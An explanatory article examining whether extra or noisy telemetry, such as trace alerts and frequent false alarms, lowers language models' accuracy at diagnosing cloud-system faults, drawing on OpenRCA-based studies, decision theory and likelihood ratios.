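# Whether noisy, high-volume input makes language models worse at diagnosis

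## Diagnosis from mixed evidence, and what counts as distraction

Diagnosis means reasoning from symptoms back to their cause. Doctors use a patient's history, lab results and scans. Engineers use records of symptoms across a failing computer system to work out which component failed and how, which they call root cause analysis. In both fields, people now give the evidence to large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that take in and produce text. There is usually a lot of evidence, of different kinds, and much of it is unrelated to the fault. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) found that language models diagnosing cloud faults often became more accurate when one kind of evidence was withheld. This is surprising because a good diagnostician ignores irrelevant evidence, so having more of it should do no harm. How to interpret such a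 result depends on what the extra evidence was and how it affected the rest of the evidence.

### One slow service

One online shop consists of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Frontend serves the pages, Checkout takes the order, and Shipping works out the delivery. If Shipping responds slowly, Checkout has to wait for it and the customer at Frontend waits for both, so all three look slow, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out about this shop in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*. At 09:09:06 on 20 March 2022, one running copy of Shipping, shippingservice-1, came under a heavy load of disk reads. The right diagnosis names that copy and the disk reads, because "Frontend is slow" is true but doesn't identify the cause.

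An engineer on call would turn to the telemetry, the records that a running system produces about itself. It comes in three kinds. A metric is a number measured at regular intervals, such as memory use or disk reads. A log is a text record that a program writes when something happens. A trace records one request's path through the services that handled it, and each call along the path is a span with a start time and a duration. A caller's duration includes the time of whatever it called, so a delay in the lowest span also appears as a symptom in every span above it. In a sample trace from a banking system, the durations run from 80 at the entrance to 66 at the seventh span down.

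Nobody reads all of this, so automatic detectors raise alerts on signals that look abnormal. A common rule for metrics gives each new reading v an anomaly score of |v − μ|/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent readings, and raises an alert when the score passes 3. An alert means only that the reading is unusual compared with the last few minutes. The cause may be the fault itself, a symptom of the fault, or routine activity.

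The largest anomaly is often a symptom rather than the cause. The day after the shipping fault, the same shop had an incident that started in the product catalogue. Response times rose from about 361 to about 1,850 in the catalogue, and from about 918 to more than 13,000 at Frontend. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, correctly named the catalogue when it had to answer at once, but chose Frontend when told to analyse the data step by step first.

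### OpenRCA and its scoring

Both incidents come from *OpenRCA* (2025), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the benchmark used in much of the research on language models and cloud faults. It contains 335 failures: 148 from the shop (labeled "Market" in the benchmark), 136 from a bank and 51 from a telecom database system. The telemetry totals 68.5 gigabytes and 523 million lines.

No language model can read that much data directly. A model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. Xu and colleagues tested models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens. To get a prompt down to about 100,000 tokens, they kept one reading per minute and only 53 of 1,263 kinds of metric. They also tried an agent, a language model that works in steps and can call tools to fetch or analyse evidence. In their version, one model decides what to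 look at next and another writes and runs Python code on the files, so only the results enter the context window.

The team began with 1,753 failure records, cut the larger collections down to 412 for balance, and had three experienced engineers check each record against its telemetry. It dropped any record whose labelled cause the engineers could not find in the data. This matters for any argument about distraction because the remaining files contain the evidence for the right answer, although careless sampling can still remove it before the model reads anything.

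For each failure, the model gets a 30-minute window, the number of faults in it, and lists of the possible components and reasons. Depending on the query, it must identify the component, the reason, the start time, or some combination of these. Scoring is all or nothing, so in the shipping case, where the model must give both the component and the reason, an answer with the right component but the wrong reason scores zero. A start time counts as correct if it is within a minute of the true one. Blind guessing would get the component right 4.92% of the time, the reason 11.06% and the start time 3.33%.

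Other studies score the same failures more generously. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) report a partial score alongside the strict one in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* Riddell and colleagues let the model rank several answers and count a hit if the right one is in the top three. Five-point changes under different scoring rules therefore can't be compared directly.

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases with the agent. Scores have since risen, but not across the board. According to Gopal and Krishnan, RCAFlow, a system that turns troubleshooting documents into fixed workflows, reaches 40.44% on Bank, 34.46% on Market and 47.06% on Telecom. Without its knowledge base, it drops to 12.50%, 10.14% and 15.69%. When Lee and colleagues gave two 2026 frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a single prompt of pre-selected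 anomalies per incident, they solved 10.5% and 10.6%. A low score on these cases reflects the model's input and its knowledge of the system at least as much as its general ability.

### A definition of distraction

Call the original evidence E and the added input X. Let Acc(E) be the share of cases that a model diagnoses correctly from E, and Acc(E + X) the share it gets right when X is there too and nothing else has changed. Distraction is a positive value of

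Acc(E) − Acc(E + X)

on two conditions: all of E still reaches the model intact, and X gives no good reason to change the answer. Suppose a model finds the shipping fault, and others like it, in 60 cases out of 100 from the disk metrics and the map of service calls. Add a few hundred routine log lines from an unrelated service, and it finds 52. The eight lost points are distraction.

Both conditions exclude results that could be mistaken for distraction. Xu and colleagues compared two prompts with equal numbers of metrics. One contained metrics that engineers had picked as useful, and the other contained a balanced random draw. Claude 3.5 solved 5.37% of cases with the picked metrics and 3.88% with the random ones. This difference cannot show distraction, because the random prompt lacked some of the useful metrics, so the comparison was between E and something poorer than E.

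A model can have good reasons for a wrong diagnosis. If an experimenter added a convincing forged error message from the database to every case, a careful engineer would blame the database too, so the drop in accuracy would measure how convincing the forgery was.

Genuine evidence is the harder case, because traces from a real incident are only partly useful and can sometimes mislead even a careful reader. A hold-out experiment, which removes one type of input and measures the change in accuracy, tests this kind of evidence. Whether an ideal reasoner could also become less accurate when given such evidence can be answered mathematically.

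### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces earlier versions of this idea to Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

For diagnosis the proof is short. Let the reasoner name one suspect h, and score 1 if it is right and 0 if not; expected utility is then simply the chance of being right. Without X the best it can do is name the likeliest suspect. With X it can pick the likeliest suspect separately for each thing x that X might turn out to contain. So the theorem comes down to

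Σₓ maxₕ P(h and x) ≥ maxₕ Σₓ P(h and x).

The left side is the chance of being right after seeing x, and the right side is the chance without seeing it. Choosing an answer for each x cannot do worse than using one answer for every x, because the reasoner can always give that same answer each time.

In an invented set of 100 incidents, Shipping is at fault 60 times and the database 40 times. Without further evidence, the reasoner always answers "Shipping" and is right 60 times. Suppose it can also check for a log line that appears in 90% of database faults (36 incidents) and 20% of Shipping faults (12 incidents). It should answer "database" when the line is present and "Shipping" when it is absent, which makes it right 36 + 48 = 84 times. In the 12 Shipping incidents where the line appears, it changes a right answer to a wrong one. This doesn't mean the reasoning is flawed. Ahmed and Salow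 stress in *Don't Look Now* that the gain holds in expectation, and a particular piece of evidence may mislead. If the line were equally common in both kinds of fault, the reasoner would ignore it and still be right 60 times.

The theorem has conditions, and a failed diagnosis may break any of them. Good required that looking use negligible resources. Skyrms lists other conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change the facts or the available choices, as it does in Skyrms's example of a film comedian who lights a match to make sure it is dry. Reading recorded telemetry meets this condition, but restarting a live service to see what happens might not. The reasoner must also revise its probabilities correctly, then choose the best option, and know beforehand that it will do both. The proof also requires a decision theory like the one the statistician Leonard Savage set out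 in 1954, which treats states of the world, acts and outcomes as separate.

Philosophers have found cases outside these limits. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock face with sixty possible hand positions. If the hand is at 53, the observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three positions have the wrong parity, so an observer who then bets on whether the position is odd or even will always favour the wrong side. This happens because the observer cannot pin down the evidence exactly. Text in a prompt is exact, but a model that takes in a long table only roughly may have a similar problem, with the imprecision coming from the model rather than the text.

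Getting from what a reasoner expects to what an experiment measures requires one further assumption, that the reasoner's probabilities match how often things really happen. Hosiasson made this assumption in one of her two arguments, and Torsell notes that under it the better-informed bettor actually gains at least as much as the other. A reasoner that wrongly believes every alert is rare can update flawlessly on that belief and still become less accurate with each alert it reads.

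Honest evidence can mislead an ideal reasoner in a single case, but it cannot lower the reasoner's average accuracy over a fair sample of cases. So if adding X in a hold-out experiment lowers accuracy by more than chance variation while E stays intact, the fault lies with the reasoner or with how someone prepared the input. Ahmed and Salow cite Geanakoplos (1989), who traced such failures to imperfect processing. Two of the causes he lists, forgetfulness and taking a signal at face value, are easy to imagine in a language model with a long prompt.

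### Six things that "noisy input" can mean

Papers on diagnosis use "noise" to mean at least six different problems. In the examples below, those for irrelevant content, length and measurement noise are invented variations on the shipping fault, and the rest come from experiments.

| Trouble | Example | Distraction in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant content | Someone pastes the shop's price list in next to the disk readings | Yes |
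| Length alone | The same readings, with thousands of blank lines between them | Yes, as long as everything fits |
| False alarms | A memory metric at the bank sets off the detector in 97% of fault-free windows (Lee and colleagues) | Yes, if the model could know that the alert is routine |
| Over-reliance on one input type | Models follow the calls in trace alerts and overlook which machine hosts a service (Riddell and colleagues) | A habit of the model, which can cause distraction |
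| Overflow | Some models' tokenizers split a prompt into more tokens than the window holds (Xu and colleagues) | No, part of E is lost |
| Measurement noise | A faulty counter adds random error to every disk reading and buries the rise at 09:09 | No, E itself is damaged |

False alarms are hard to classify. The bank's memory metric rises and falls every five minutes as the software clears out unused data, and a detector that compares it with the previous five minutes misses the full cycle. A reader who knew the figure of 97% would dismiss the alert. The prompt that Lee and colleagues examined gave no such figure, and presented this alert in the same format as one from a metric that rarely moves without a fault. If a model is misled by that prompt, its error is partly excusable, because much of it comes from how the input was prepared. A model that has the metric's history and still follows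 the alert is distracted in the full sense.

Over-reliance on one type of input differs from the rest because it is a property of the model, not of the input. A model that attends only to traces will do badly on any case where the answer is in the logs, even if no extra material has been added. Over-reliance can help when the type the model relies on is the informative one. It becomes distraction when adding that type makes the model miss an answer it would otherwise have reached.

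Overflow and measurement noise lower accuracy because information is lost. Good's theorem does not rule this out, since even a perfect reasoner does worse with half a file or a scrambled one. A larger context window or a shorter prompt fixes overflow, but no model, however skilled, can recover a rise that the counter never recorded properly.

In practice, these problems occur together. Many routine alerts make the input long, and if it is long enough, real evidence no longer fits in the context window. The trace alerts that Riddell and colleagues removed were both noisy and numerous, and the models relied on them too heavily. Several of the explanations in the table could therefore account for a rise in accuracy after the alerts were removed.

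## Removing traces improved the diagnosis of cloud faults

Riddell and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested how well language models reason about a fault after other software has searched the data for it. Each model got a list of alerts and a map of the system, rather than raw telemetry, and had to name three suspects in order of likelihood. The team then repeated the runs, leaving out the alerts from one type of input each time. The models did worse without alerts from metrics or logs, but often did better without those from traces.

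### Two systems and 300 faults

About half of the faults, 148, are the Market cases from OpenRCA, which come from the online shop where Shipping slowed down. The other 152 come from GAIA, a public collection of telemetry from a smaller test application called MicroSS. Faults in MicroSS occur in only ten places, the two running copies of each of five services, and there are five kinds: high memory use, session timeouts, missing files, crashed processes and wrong permissions. Faults in the shop are much harder to diagnose because there are 56 possible locations and 15 kinds of fault. A shop fault can be in a service, in one copy of a service, or in a host, the machine that runs the copies. Hosts account for 51 of the 148 shop faults.

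GAIA originally contained 16,205 deliberately injected faults, 95.5% of them session timeouts. The team removed faults that overlapped in time or fell into gaps in the telemetry, which left 4,343, and then reduced the number of common faults. It also added time-shifted copies of rare faults, so the 152 cases are not all independent.

### How the telemetry became alerts

Each input type had its own detector. For metrics, the team used the three-standard-deviation rule described earlier. Each alert recorded the time, the component, the metric's name, and whether its value rose or fell.

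A program called Drain sorted the log messages into templates by separating the fixed wording from the parts that vary, so "User 12 logged in" and "User 97 logged in" would share a template. The team kept error messages and rare templates. When one template flooded the log during a fault, the team kept only its first appearance for each component.

For traces, the team used an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds unusual data points. It repeatedly picks a random feature, such as response time, and splits the data at a random value until every point is alone. Suppose 999 calls from Checkout to Shipping take about 20 milliseconds and one takes 1,700. Almost any first split on response time isolates the slow call, while isolating an ordinary call takes many more splits. The algorithm averages the number of splits needed to isolate each point over many random trees, and a low average marks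 an anomaly. The team applied it to the response time and status code of each pair of caller and callee. A trace alert gives the time, the caller and callee, the operation, and a label of either "slow" or an error code of 400 or 500.

Metric and trace alerts mark only the first abnormal value, according to a prompt given to the model and reproduced in *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), the master's thesis behind the paper. A call that was a little slow for one second therefore looks the same as one that was a hundred times too slow for ten minutes.

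In an illustration in the thesis, one failing request passes through three calls in a row and produces four trace alerts. All three calls raise a slowness alert with the same timestamp, and the last also raises an error alert. The logs contain only one line that explains these alerts, an error recorded when the last service refused the request.

Along with the alerts, the models could consult a knowledge graph, a map of the system in which components are nodes joined by labelled links. The links show which service calls which, which service each copy belongs to, and which host runs each copy. The team built the graphs by hand from documentation and configuration files, so errors in them are unlikely to have caused bad diagnoses.

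### Six models and three workflows

The team tested six open-weight models from 2024 or 2025: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), a 70-billion version of DeepSeek-R1, and Command R+ (104 billion). The team used only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because companies often want to keep telemetry in house for privacy and security.

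In the simplest workflow, Straight-Shot, the model gets all the alerts and the whole graph in one prompt and answers once. The other two workflows are agents. Under ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), the model gets the alerts in its prompt but must look up the graph with tools, reading each result before choosing the next call. The tools can list a component's neighbours and its alerts, or find every route between two components. Under Plan-and-Execute, the model first writes a plan of investigation, then carries it out step by step, revising it as it goes. The DeepSeek-R1 version could not call tools and ran only as Straight-Shot, which makes sixteen pairings of model and workflow.

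The team also varied the format of the input, sorting the alerts by time or grouping them by component, and writing the graph as a plain list or in JSON, a data format with more punctuation. Running 16 pairings on 300 faults in all four combinations of format accounts for 19,200 of the study's 48,000 runs. The other 28,800 are presumably the hold-outs. Altogether the runs took 228 days of computing time.

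### Four measures and low scores

A diagnosis can be partly right, so the team used four scores. Location accuracy gives credit for the right component, and fault-type accuracy gives credit for the right kind of fault. Full-hypothesis accuracy requires both in the same suspect. If the true fault is heavy disk reads in Shipping, a model that lists a memory fault in Shipping as its first suspect and heavy disk reads in Checkout as its second earns credit for location and fault type but not for the full hypothesis.

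The fourth score, path validity, applies to the model's account of how the fault spread. For each suspect, the model must describe a path through the graph from the cause to one of the alerts. The path is valid if every link in it exists in the graph.

On each measure, a run scores 1 if the right answer comes first among the three suspects, 0.67 if it comes second, 0.33 if it comes third, and 0 if it is missing. The hold-out results are changes in the average score. The table shows the best average score any pairing reached with all alerts present, alongside the average for random guessing.

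| Measure | GAIA, guessing | GAIA, best pairing | Market, guessing | Market, best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Fault type | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Full hypothesis | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Path validity | – | 0.75 | – | 0.65 |

These scores are poor. In identifying the type of fault on the shop, even the best pairing barely beat guessing, and several did worse. The best score for full hypotheses across both systems, from the larger Qwen 3 under ReAct, works out at about 0.20.

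### What happened when each input type was missing

Metrics mattered most for finding the faulty component. Removing them lowered location accuracy in nearly every pairing, typically by 0.07 to 0.15. Logs mattered most for naming the fault, which makes sense because an error message often describes the problem in words. Removing logs lowered fault-type accuracy by as much as 0.13.

Removing traces usually raised path validity, by up to 0.28. It also raised full-hypothesis accuracy, by up to 0.06 in one passage of the paper and up to 0.07 in another. On 300 faults, a gain of 0.06 means 18 more complete diagnoses ranked first. That is a large improvement, since the best pairing averaged only about 0.20 to begin with.

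Riddell and colleagues illustrate the harm from losing logs with the smaller Qwen 3 under Plan-and-Execute, reporting that its fault-type accuracy fell by 0.128. With every alert present, that pairing averages only about 0.05 because 87.3% of its runs ended in an error, so a drop of 0.128 can't be right as printed. Either the example belongs to another workflow, or the hold-out comparison leaves out the failed runs, in which case its changes are not on the same scale as the scores in the table.

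To check whether changes were more than chance, the team compared scores on the same faults with and without the removed alerts, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data. The paper's chart shows changes that passed (p < 0.05) as solid bars and the rest as faded ones, but the text doesn't list which changes passed or give p-values for the gains of 0.28 and 0.06. The chart covers 192 comparisons (sixteen pairings, three missing input types and four measures), so about ten would pass by chance even if removing alerts had no effect. The time-shifted copies in GAIA also make changes somewhat too likely to pass, because the test counts each copy as a separate case.

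With so many comparisons, a pattern that recurs across models is better evidence than any single result. The loss of location accuracy without metrics recurs in this way, as does the gain in path validity without traces, though to a lesser degree. The figure of 0.06 is weaker evidence because it is the largest of sixteen noisy results, and the largest tends to overstate the real effect.

The hold-out figures also combine the two systems, which makes the result harder to explain. A combined gain of 0.06 could come from a gain of about 0.12 on GAIA and none on the shop. It could also come from the shop alone, but that would require a gain there of about 0.12, twice the best score any pairing reached on it.

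### Why trace alerts might have misled the models

Riddell and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement, both based on reading the models' output. The models focused on the calls named in trace alerts and overlooked other relationships, such as which host runs which service. The trace alerts were also so numerous and noisy that they obscured rare but important signals. Without the trace alerts, the models explored in a more focused way and stayed closer to the graph.

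The first reason is most convincing for host faults. Suppose a machine running copies of Shipping, Cart and Payment has an overloaded disk. All three services slow down, and so does everything that calls them. The trace alerts list a dozen slow calls between services, but none identifies the machine, because a trace alert lists only a caller and a callee. A model that follows the calls will blame one of the services, even though a single alert on the host's disk metric identifies the overloaded disk.

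If this is what happened, removing traces should help most with the 51 host faults in the shop and least on GAIA, where every fault lies in a copy of a service. The combined figures can't confirm this pattern. A gain mainly on GAIA would count against the first reason and leave the second, the number of trace alerts, as the main explanation.

Traces do contain useful information about hosts once they are aggregated. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that groups slow services by the machine they run on before a language model reasons about them. On OpenRCA's telecom cases, removing traces lowered the system's accuracy by 45.1 percentage points. On the shop cases, removing any single part of the system changed accuracy by at most three points.

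This suggests that the form of the trace alerts was as much at fault as the models. By Good's theorem, if deleting traces really does help, either the model misused them or the preparation spoiled them, and the preparation removed information a careful reader would need. An engineer who saw that Frontend waited 1,800 milliseconds for Checkout, and that Checkout spent 1,790 of those waiting for Shipping, would discount the first delay. Nobody can do that subtraction with two alerts that both read "slow". The alerts also didn't show how often each one fires when nothing is wrong.

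In the thesis, Riddell recommends giving the model a summary such as "latency bottleneck detected in webservice1" instead of separate trace alerts. The study did not test such summaries, so it is unknown whether they would make traces help diagnosis rather than hinder it.

The filtering also limits what can be concluded about noise from the result. Every alert in the prompt had already passed a detector, so the models never had to pick out a fault from ordinary traffic. Many of the trace alerts that hindered diagnosis would have been real symptoms, because the fault had slowed those calls. A real symptom is probably harder to set aside than irrelevant text because it is related to the fault.

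### Valid paths and correct diagnoses

The biggest gain from removing traces was in path validity, which is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. A path can start from the wrong component and still use only links that exist. Under ReAct, Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path in 73% of runs on the shop but a correct full hypothesis in 1.7%, while the smaller Qwen 3 gave a valid path in 2% of runs on GAIA and a correct full hypothesis in 29%.

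Part of the gain may be an artefact of how the graph represents calls. A trace alert can name two running copies of services, such as webservice1 calling redisservice2, but the graph records calls only between services. The full path therefore runs from webservice1 to webservice, then to redisservice, and then to redisservice2. The team knew that models skipped the intermediate steps. When it later used another model to grade the reasoning, it gave this pair as an example of what not to penalise. If the path check made no such allowance, a model that copied the direct link from a trace alert would fail, even if its idea of how the fault spread was correct. Without trace alerts, it would have no direct link to copy and would have to find the path in the graph.

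Formatting also changed path validity, even when the evidence stayed the same. Writing the graph as a list instead of JSON raised path validity by more than 0.15 for Command R+, which is over half of the largest gain from removing traces. It also produced significant gains for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. The list did not consistently improve location, type or full-hypothesis scores. Sorting the alerts by time or by component seldom made a significant difference, and the better order varied by model.

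A better test would compare the model's path with the one the fault really took. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) did this for 5,000 agent runs, using fault paths checked by hand. Agents often named the right component but failed to reconstruct how the fault had spread, especially the links between affected services. No such comparison exists for the runs without traces, so the gain of 0.28 is evidence that the models kept closer to the map, but only weak evidence that they understood the faults better.

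### Which reasoning failures predicted wrong answers

The team also studied how the models reasoned. It drafted a list of typical failures from 30 outputs and refined it over seven more rounds of 20 outputs each, ending with 16 kinds of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not one of the models tested, then marked these failures in 3,073 transcripts. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The thesis reports the share of transcripts with each failure.

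| Failure | Straight-Shot | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Unsupported causal claim | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Invented evidence | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Anchoring | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Repetition without progress | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts | 0% | 5% | 13% |

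Some less common failures predicted a wrong answer better than the most common ones did. Weak evidence appeared in most transcripts, whether or not the diagnosis was right. It was even associated with slightly better results because of how the team scored the runs. A run counted as flawed if any of its three suspects had the flaw, and as correct if any suspect was right, so a run with a correct first guess could still count as flawed because its third guess was badly supported.

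The last four warning signs in the table were the clearest. When any of them was present, the share of correct answers for location, type and full hypothesis was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. These are correlations, and a hard case could cause both the anchoring (settling early on one suspect and not exploring others) and the wrong answer.

Anchoring and arbitrary choice of evidence both fit the idea that trace alerts misled the models. A model that fixes on the first slow call and never checks the host would show both failures. Testing the idea would require comparing how often these failures occur with and without traces. But the graded transcripts seem to come only from runs with every alert present, since GPT-5's sample was drawn from a pool of 19,200, exactly the number of such runs. If so, there are no failure rates for runs without traces.

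The definition of arbitrary choice is also in tension with the explanation for the hold-out results. GPT-5 was told to count it as a failure when a model passed over the earliest, most frequent or most voluminous alerts without giving a reason. A model that silently ignored many trace alerts and followed one rare metric could therefore be marked as failing for doing what the explanation implies it should do. Yet the runs with this mark were less often correct. The definition covers several rules of thumb at once, so this doesn't refute the claim that frequent alerts hid rare ones, but it suggests that following the most prominent evidence often helped models reach the correct diagnosis.

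### Agents rarely did better than a single prompt

ReAct and Plan-and-Execute often did no better than Straight-Shot at naming the component and the fault, even though these agents can look up the evidence they need. Accuracy fell most for the two smallest models, especially under Plan-and-Execute. On GAIA, Llama 3.2 included the right component among its three suspects in 31% of Straight-Shot runs, 23% of ReAct runs and 5% of Plan-and-Execute runs. For the smaller Qwen 3, the figures were 49%, 43% and 7%. Many of the smaller models' runs failed, and under Plan-and-Execute 77.3% of Llama 3.2's runs ended in an error.

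One exception was the smaller Qwen 3 on the shop, where ReAct raised its rate of finding the component from 19% to 33%. Agents also helped some models give valid paths. On GAIA, Llama 3.3's rate of valid paths rose from 61% with Straight-Shot to 73% with ReAct and 78% with Plan-and-Execute. This benefit depended on the model using its tools. The smaller Qwen 3 explored the graph in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs and had to guess at the links in the rest.

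Riddell calls the overhead of these extra steps the "agentic tax". On average, ReAct took 40% longer than Straight-Shot, and Plan-and-Execute took 354% longer. Riddell proposes that below a certain level of ability, planning and choosing tools use up more of a model's capacity than they add. Size alone doesn't determine that level. Command R+, the largest of the six models, scored lower on full hypotheses than the smaller Qwen 3 on both systems, with both Straight-Shot and ReAct.

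These results provide little evidence on whether agents can avoid distraction by reading selectively, because the prompt in all three workflows already contained the complete list of alerts. The tools were mainly for exploring the graph, so an agent began with the same large volume of trace alerts as a model answering in a single step.

### Does selection matter more than length?

Riddell concludes from the hold-outs that "context selection is more important than context length". Riddell applies this to systems that fetch all the telemetry that seems relevant and put it into the prompt, and warns that different types of input can compete with each other as well as complement each other.

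The experiments give this some support. Leaving out metrics or logs also shortened the prompt, but accuracy fell, so a shorter prompt is not better in itself. However, the trace alerts were bulky, so removing them took out much of the prompt's length along with the misleading content, and either or both could explain the improvement. Overflowing the context window is a less likely explanation, since every model could take in at least 128,000 tokens and the team had thinned out the logs to make the alerts fit.

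A control with filler of the same length would help separate the effect of length or clutter from the effect of the trace alerts' content. Each trace alert would be replaced with a neutral line of equal length, such as a routine entry from a healthy service, and the metrics and logs would stay the same. If accuracy stayed as low as it was with the traces, the cause would be length or clutter, but if it rose to the level of the trace-free runs, the cause would be the alerts' content. Another control would keep every trace alert and restore the durations removed during preparation, to see how much of the harm came from the labels. Riddell and colleagues ran neither control, but they published their code and results, so others could run both, including on models newer than the six in the study.

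## Rare decisive signals among frequent false alarms

Riddell and colleagues gave their models alerts without saying how often each one fires when nothing is wrong. Lee and colleagues at Hanyang University examined the effect of leaving out this information in a November 2026 study. In the bank's incidents from OpenRCA, the signal with the largest anomaly score rarely belonged to the faulty component, and the prompt contained no information that would justify discounting it.

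### Two alerts from the same server

The prompt came from an earlier diagnosis system. *OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) turned telemetry into short text descriptions. For metrics, it used the three-standard-deviation rule and sorted the alerts by score. It also kept log lines containing words such as "error" or "fail", and calls slower than 95% of calls of the same type.

Lee and colleagues ran the same processing on periods without a fault. They removed every incident from ten days of telemetry, along with the five minutes before and after it, and divided the rest into ten-minute windows, so any alert in these windows is a false alarm.

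Tomcat01 is one of four servers that run the bank's Java programs. The alert on its Java memory is the routine one described earlier, which fires in 97% of the fault-free windows. The detector flagged the same server's cache memory in only 17 windows over the ten days, 13 of them during incidents. The prompt lists both alerts with a score but no history, so someone with only the prompt could not tell which was worth following.

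### What each alert is worth as evidence

The strength of an alert as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(alert | fault) / P(alert | no fault).

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a fault before the alert by this ratio gives the odds after it. For the Java metric, the denominator is 0.97 and the numerator cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.97, or about 1.03. If the chance of a fault was 10% before the alert, it is at most 10.3% afterwards.

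For cache memory, 13 of the 17 alerts (76%) came during incidents. That share depends partly on how much of the ten days the incidents took up, so it is not a likelihood ratio, but the study's other counts allow a rough estimate of one. Thirteen alerts across 136 incidents is a rate of about 9.6%, and four alerts across 1,269 fault-free windows is a rate of about 0.3%, so the ratio is about 30. An alert would then raise a 10% chance of a fault to about 77%. With so few alerts, the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

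*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* classifies a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 as a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease. *Sense and sensibility*, which applies likelihood ratios to alarm rules for measurements over time, treats anything above 10 as strong evidence. By these standards, the Java alert is nearly worthless as evidence and the cache alert is strong evidence, even if the Java alert has the larger score.

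Both calculations concern whether anything is wrong. Diagnosis also requires identifying the faulty component, which means comparing incidents that Tomcat01 caused with incidents that something else caused. Java programs still clear their memory when another component fails, so the Java alert is probably just as uninformative here. The cache alert may lose some of its value, since a fault elsewhere could also disturb Tomcat01's cache.

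### Two base rates

A positive result from a strong test can still be weak grounds for a diagnosis if the disease is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, with a test that detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of women have cancer, then among 1,000 women the test flags 8 who are ill and 99 who are healthy, so only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. People who forget how rare the disease is overestimate that figure, an error called base-rate neglect.

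Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that there is a second base rate to neglect, which is how often the cue occurs. In Shavit's example, two cues each predict an outcome 75% of the time, but the common one coincides with it 18 times and the rare one 6 times. Anyone who counts coincidences without dividing by how often each cue occurs will think the common cue is the better predictor. Experiments since about 1980 have found this effect in people, but Shavit's proposal that the two kinds of neglect vary independently is still untested.

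This mistake is easy to make with the bank's logs. When Java clears out unused memory, it writes a line containing the words "Allocation Failure", and the keyword filter treats that line as an error. The four Tomcat servers produced such alerts in 82–87% of fault-free windows. In the incidents where the line appeared, the server that wrote it was the cause only 8–15% of the time. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, since the bank has 14 possible faulty components, according to *EviRCA*. The line still looks like a good clue because it is so common that it will be present in most incidents that a Tomcat server causes.

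### How a short comparison interval creates false alarms

When the few readings before an incident window miss part of the Java metric's five-minute cycle, their standard deviation is too small, so the next ordinary peak looks extreme.

Suppose the last five readings were 610, 640, 660, 690 and 650 megabytes. Their mean is 650 and their standard deviation is about 26, so a peak of 1,000 megabytes scores (1,000 − 650)/26, or about 13. Over several days the mean might be 700 and the standard deviation 170, and the same peak would score less than 2. When Lee and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation from the whole fault-free period, the share of fault-free windows with a Java memory alert fell from 97% to 4%.

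A regular cycle makes the problem worse, but it would occur without one. For example, a signal might be pure random noise, read once a minute, with each reading in a ten-minute window judged against the mean and standard deviation of the five readings before the window. By a rough calculation, at least one reading would score above 3 in about a quarter of such windows. With an accurate standard deviation, that would happen in less than 3% of them.

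The trace detector had a different flaw, because OpsAgent's released code sets the threshold for a slow call from the calls in the incident window itself, so some calls always exceed it. Two components, IG01 and IG02, had slow-call alerts in 97–98% of fault-free windows. *TrioXpert* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a database timeout on another system in which only 12 of more than 8,000 spans were abnormal. Flagging the slowest 5% would mark about 400.

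As a result, the faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of the bank's incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%. With 14 components, choosing the component with the largest score was hardly better than choosing at random. The 99% also overstates how well the scores detected faults, because components such as IG01 and the Tomcat servers were candidates in most windows whether or not they had failed.

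Hospitals have the same problem with alarms. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms require any action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, and staff who hear the rest all day respond more slowly. Nurses can learn from experience which alarms are routine, but a model that reads one incident at a time has to get that information from its prompt or training.

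### What 640 diagnoses showed about the model

Lee and colleagues tested how a model handles such a prompt by having Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, diagnose 80 of the bank's incidents eight times each. Claude Opus 5 labelled each of the 640 reasoning records twice, a third judgement settled disagreements, and the researchers reviewed the results.

In every record, the model examined at least two candidates and considered how the fault might have spread. Yet in 76% of them it justified its final choice by citing a large anomaly score, and in 68% the choice departed from its own analysis of the spread. In 66% it supported its answer with a signal that belonged to a different component.

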